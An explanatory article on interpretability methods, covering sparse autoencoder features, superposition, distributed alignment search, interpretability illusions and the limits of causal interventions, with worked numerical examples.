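A different result emerged when another language model judged whether the answers were correct. On questions about known entities, the ablation raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of correct answers from 8% to zero. The share that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%. The ablation had made the model invent more answers, which the comparison with random sets could not reveal. The unedited model also got only 8% right on entities it supposedly knew, so these questions left little room to measure a loss of correct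 answers.

Vicentino was following up on two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, one more active for known entities and the other for unknown ones. Che and Li tested the original pair and confirmed that both features detect what their labels describe, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. When the unknown-entity feature was strongly steered from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt, the model declined to answer 79% of questions, up from 33%.

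Natural values had much less effect. Che and Li copied them between paired questions, as in their test of known-versus-unknown directions. In questions about known entities, copying in the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 12% of the natural difference in declining, and copying in the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The same kind of edit can work with the right direction, since setting a refusal direction to its average value on refused requests raised refusals by 29 percentage points.

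Che and Li also tested whether the known-entity feature helps the model answer correctly. Questions that call a game "Battlefield Play4Free" are easier for the model than questions that call it "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the feature's activation. When they copied the whole activation vector at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name question, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they copied only the feature's value, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The activation vector at the name therefore contains information that improves the answer, but the known-entity feature carries almost none of it.

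## When one feature can be changed on its own

Copying the known-entity feature's value left the model's accuracy where it was. The model may have no use for that feature when it answers, but the same result would appear if the information also lay along other directions, or if later layers read it from somewhere else. The isolation assumption combines five conditions:

1. The property lies along one direction in the activations.
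2. Moving along that direction leaves other features unchanged.
3. The probe or SAE has found that direction.
4. No other feature or layer carries the property, or restores it after the edit.
5. The edited activations stay in the range the network normally handles.

Much of the evidence comes from small or modified networks, where researchers know in advance which features or pathways exist.

### One property, one direction

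Adding a fixed vector shifts every input's activations by the same amount. That suits a property that has two values or varies by degree, but some properties do neither. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. With Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), so adding the same vector gives (−1.28, 1.22). The nearest day is still Thursday, and the point is now 76% farther from the centre. A researcher would have to set both coordinates to turn Thursday into Friday.

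One test is to take the vector between two values of a feature and apply it to other values. Another is to patch along one direction, then along two or more, and check whether the extra directions help.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. SAEs can still represent a curved shape by using several features. Hoang and colleagues mention 2026 work by Bhalla and colleagues in which a group of SAE features either spanned the whole shape or divided it into small regions. If the features divide the shape, raising one of them should push the activations towards one region only. A yes-or-no property can also need more than one feature, as with the two-feature maze code in Stan.

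### Overlapping directions

Let d₁ and d₂ be two feature directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3, and suppose later layers read each feature as d·h. Adding 5 units of d₁ raises the reading of d₂ by

5 × (d₁·d₂) = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

If the second reading started at 0 and a later neuron switches on above 1, the edit has switched on the second feature as well. At 3 units the reading rises only to 0.9, so the neuron stays off. An edit that appears to have no side effect can therefore have one when it is made slightly stronger.

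With only two features, the researcher can correct for the overlap. Adding 5.49d₁ − 1.65d₂ raises the first reading by 5 and leaves the second at 0. This is generally impossible when there are more features than dimensions, because no nonzero vector is perpendicular to all the other features' directions.

This crowding is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in 2022. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt their model. It squeezes a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then tries to recover them:

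h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The simplest way for two features to share a dimension is to have opposite directions. If only the first is active, at 0.6, the second feature's output is −0.6 before the ReLU, which sets it to 0, so there is no interference. If both are active at 0.6, they cancel and the network loses both. Sharing causes little error as long as the two features rarely occur together.

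Bal's results fit this reasoning. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature had a dimension to itself. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, 26% of features did when each was absent from 30% of inputs, 2% did at 60%, and none did at 80%. In the most crowded case, 160 features shared 20 dimensions and each overlapped slightly with many others. Bal's figures imply a typical cosine of about 0.22, so the 0.3 in the example is not extreme for a crowded network.

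Researchers can measure interference by changing one feature and measuring the effect on as many others as possible. Bal uses a ratio called specificity, which is the change in the target feature's output divided by the average change in the others. A single measurement isn't enough in a language model because the effect of removing a feature depends on the context.

### Has the method found the direction?

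Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if the decoder direction of some SAE entry is close to it. This similarity doesn't show when the encoder activates the entry, so Bal's July 2026 audit also checked whether the entry was active when the known feature was present.

The toy network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, keeping the 22 most important and dropping the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 entries on those 8 dimensions and compared a good SAE, which used 4 entries at a time, with a degraded one, which used 13. Bal matched each known feature to the entry with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each known feature alone 500 times. If the matching entry was never active, ablating it could have no effect, so Bal called the match causally inert.

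| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert, out of all 22 best matches | 2 | 17 |
| Second run: passed the 0.90 test | 22 | 18 |
| Second run: passed the test but inert | 2 | 3 |
| Second run: median specificity of ablation | 133.8 | 68.3 |

In Bal's second run, which made the training fully repeatable, 17% of recovered features were causally inert in the degraded SAE and 9% in the well-trained one. This is a fairer comparison than Bal's headline result, which puts the figures at up to 77% and 9%. The 77% is 17 of all 22 best matches, and most of those matches probably never reached the 0.90 threshold for recovery, since the recovery rate for that SAE was only 11% and Bal names just one inert feature that passed, at 0.92.

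The inert matches in the good SAE are surprising because their cosines were almost 1. Both come from features with opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 point opposite ways along the same line, and the SAE used one entry for that line. The encoder lets only positive values through, so the entry was active every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Better training would match the direction even more closely, but the entry would still not respond to feature 8. Bal attributes most of the first run's failures in the degraded SAE to competition, in which an entry has a reasonable direction but other entries keep displacing it from the 13 active ones.

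Ablating the shared entry had no effect on feature 8, but when Bal forced the entry to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the average of the others. "Causally inert" is therefore too strong a label for the opposite pairs, and a researcher who ran only the ablation would have missed a good steering direction.

The artificial setting limits these results. It has only 22 usable features, Bal tested each alone, and the second run used one random seed per SAE. A real network, by contrast, has many later layers and no list of true directions. Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using average-difference directions for 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed and 1 of those was inert, but 7 is far too few to estimate a rate. One SAE entry was the closest match for 8 unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and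 law.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also divide a property differently than a person would. The persona study suggested that feature splitting, in which several entries share one property, was one reason its single ablations did so little. Lin and colleagues suspect the same in Leela, where some features are active almost only on squares that fit their description but stay inactive on many others that fit it. For example, 99.3% of the squares where one feature was active were covered by an opposing rook along its row, but the feature was active on only 23.8% of such squares.

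Absorption happens when one property implies another. For example, an SAE might have one entry for birds and another for pigeons. A text about pigeons should activate both, but training rewards the SAE for using few entries, so it can build the bird direction into the pigeon entry and leave the bird entry off. Ablating the bird entry on that text then does nothing, and ablating the pigeon entry removes both properties. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in SAEs for language models in 2024 and found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Bal's opposite pairs also cause an entry to be off when its property is present, but in features with no such hierarchy.

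As with mislabelled features, testing the entry on varied examples first can catch both problems.

### Copies and compensation

Other features may already hold the same information before the edit. To test for this, researchers can exclude the known direction and search for another. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, did this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as predicted. In Pythia-6.9B, they barred DAS from using the best direction and the activations' main direction of variation. It still found directions that worked in 24% to 33% of cases, depending on the task. By their measure, none of the 2,232 successes relied on abnormal activity in later neurons, so the model probably had the information along more than one direction.

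Information can be spread across components as well. GPT-2 small can complete "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann" by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained DAS directions to capture this position. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time. Directions in that layer's individual attention heads never did, and the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time. A researcher who edited one head at a time would have missed the feature.

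Later layers can also restore a feature after the edit. They may recompute it from inputs that are still intact, as probably happened with Leela's three bishop features, or a backup may take over, as some attention heads do. If a feature adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 1.4 once the feature is gone, ablating the feature lowers the score by only 0.6.

To separate the two effects, researchers can repeat the ablation with later components fixed at their values from the unedited run. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 2.0. The drawback is that fixing these values combines activations that would never normally occur together.

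### Staying in the normal range

Even an edit made from natural values can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and an edit combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of average-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and a version of DAS in real networks, and found that all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

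This is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the change, but it can also switch on a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how. It reads four numbers, adds up the outputs of three units, and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) belong to class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) belong to class B. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

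Adding this vector to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero on all four natural inputs and is now 0.5. The circuit answers A, through a unit it never uses for A. On the second B input, the same vector works through the first unit, which one of the A inputs normally activates. So one edit gives the right answer both times, once by the wrong route and once by a normal one. The circuit also breaks the first condition. The average of the two A inputs scores exactly zero, so moving towards the average of class A is not a sound way to reach class A here.

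Grant and colleagues stress that whether the wrong route matters depends on the claim. It matters to someone who wants to know how the network normally decides, but not to someone who only wants a vector that controls the output.

They also tried to keep DAS closer to natural activations by penalising its distance from them during training. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. Directions that stayed closer to natural activations also transferred better to a related task. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

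### The dispute over patched subspaces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already raised a version of this problem with a network that copies its input. From the input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because h₂ is zero for every input and the output doesn't depend on h₁. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5. Replacing h₃ would give the same output. The patch has this effect because the two inputs differ in h₁, and patching that difference along the shared direction also changes h₂, which affects the output.

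They argue that this can easily happen in the MLP layers of real transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. They trained DAS directions on the task with two names and measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

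| Patched | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helped the right answer, but replacing only one direction inside it closed nearly half the gap. Removing the part of that direction that should have made no difference eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the residual-stream direction is real.

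Makelov and colleagues defended the score gap by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components like this one would be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues reply that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also object to a second experiment, on facts, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and would therefore reveal little about others.

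Their main objection is that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the copying network, h₃ is the direction that really carries the signal. Removing the part of it that the next step ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of 5. This example is weak evidence for the objection, because the same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, and rescaling what remains to length 1 gives 5 for both. With only one output number, the test can't distinguish the two directions, with or without rescaling. The general objection still holds, since a direction that a network really uses can include a part that the next step ignores. But the GPT-2 result also rests on the whole-layer patch, which found no sign that the MLP contributes.

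### Planted pathways and inflated effects

Liu and Chen tested the disagreement in language models for which the answer was known. They planted extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an edit pushed later activations out of their normal range. They then turned the pathways off again to see which successful edits had depended on them.

When the task was to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly from planted pathways that were visible as abnormal activity in individual neurons. For singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When every neuron stayed in its natural range and only the combination of their activity was abnormal, the share for pronouns fell to 6–25%.

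Distance from natural activations did not identify these false successes. On pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance because the false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A better test confined later neurons to their ranges in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision remained. It detected the visible pathways well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) but was unreliable for the others.

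In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that one kind of hidden pathway is rare. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred DAS from its best direction and the main components. Checking for out-of-range neurons caught 80–94% of the visible planted cases but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range, so it would miss most cases of the second kind in an unmodified model too.

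In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained how a part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. For a small change Δ and a gradient w, the effect on the output is w·Δ. Splitting Δ into a part along the learned direction and the perpendicular rest gives

w·Δ = w·Δ_part + w·Δ_rest

Changing part of an activation can have a larger effect than changing all of it only if the rest shifts the output the opposite way. By a rough calculation from the GPT-2 table, the rest of the MLP contributes about −55 points and the rest of the residual stream about −17. Even the direction that both sides accept has a somewhat inflated effect.

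A direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) can change a model's answer more than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects even past that point. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, changing one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the natural effect instead. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place.

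Ordinary probes and SAE features are less prone to this problem because they are not trained to have a large effect when edited. The problem could partly return if researchers test many candidates and keep the one with the strongest effect.

### Does success show that the network uses the variable?

Some methods search for a match between a network and a whole algorithm. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated.

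They also showed that such maps can be learned. On the task with two names, flexible maps made untrained, randomly initialised language models agree with the algorithm on 100% of test interventions. Linear maps came close to full agreement only in a trained model. But the proof does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data. For one algorithm in a smaller experiment, agreement stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried.

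Adding one fixed vector is far less likely to produce a false match than using a flexible map. But this restriction also rules out real features that aren't linear, such as the circular representation of the days of the week. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the map may be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system runs almost any program if any mapping counts. David Chalmers answered that each component of the program's state must have its own counterpart in the system. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof already give each variable its own part of the transformed activations, and the interventions still succeed. Chalmers's requirement therefore isn't enough unless something also limits the transformation.

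*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions the requirement that a feature be changeable on its own, because real networks may not keep different variables in separate activations. In Bal's toy network, for example, features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions along the same line, so any edit that raises the reading of one lowers the reading of the other.
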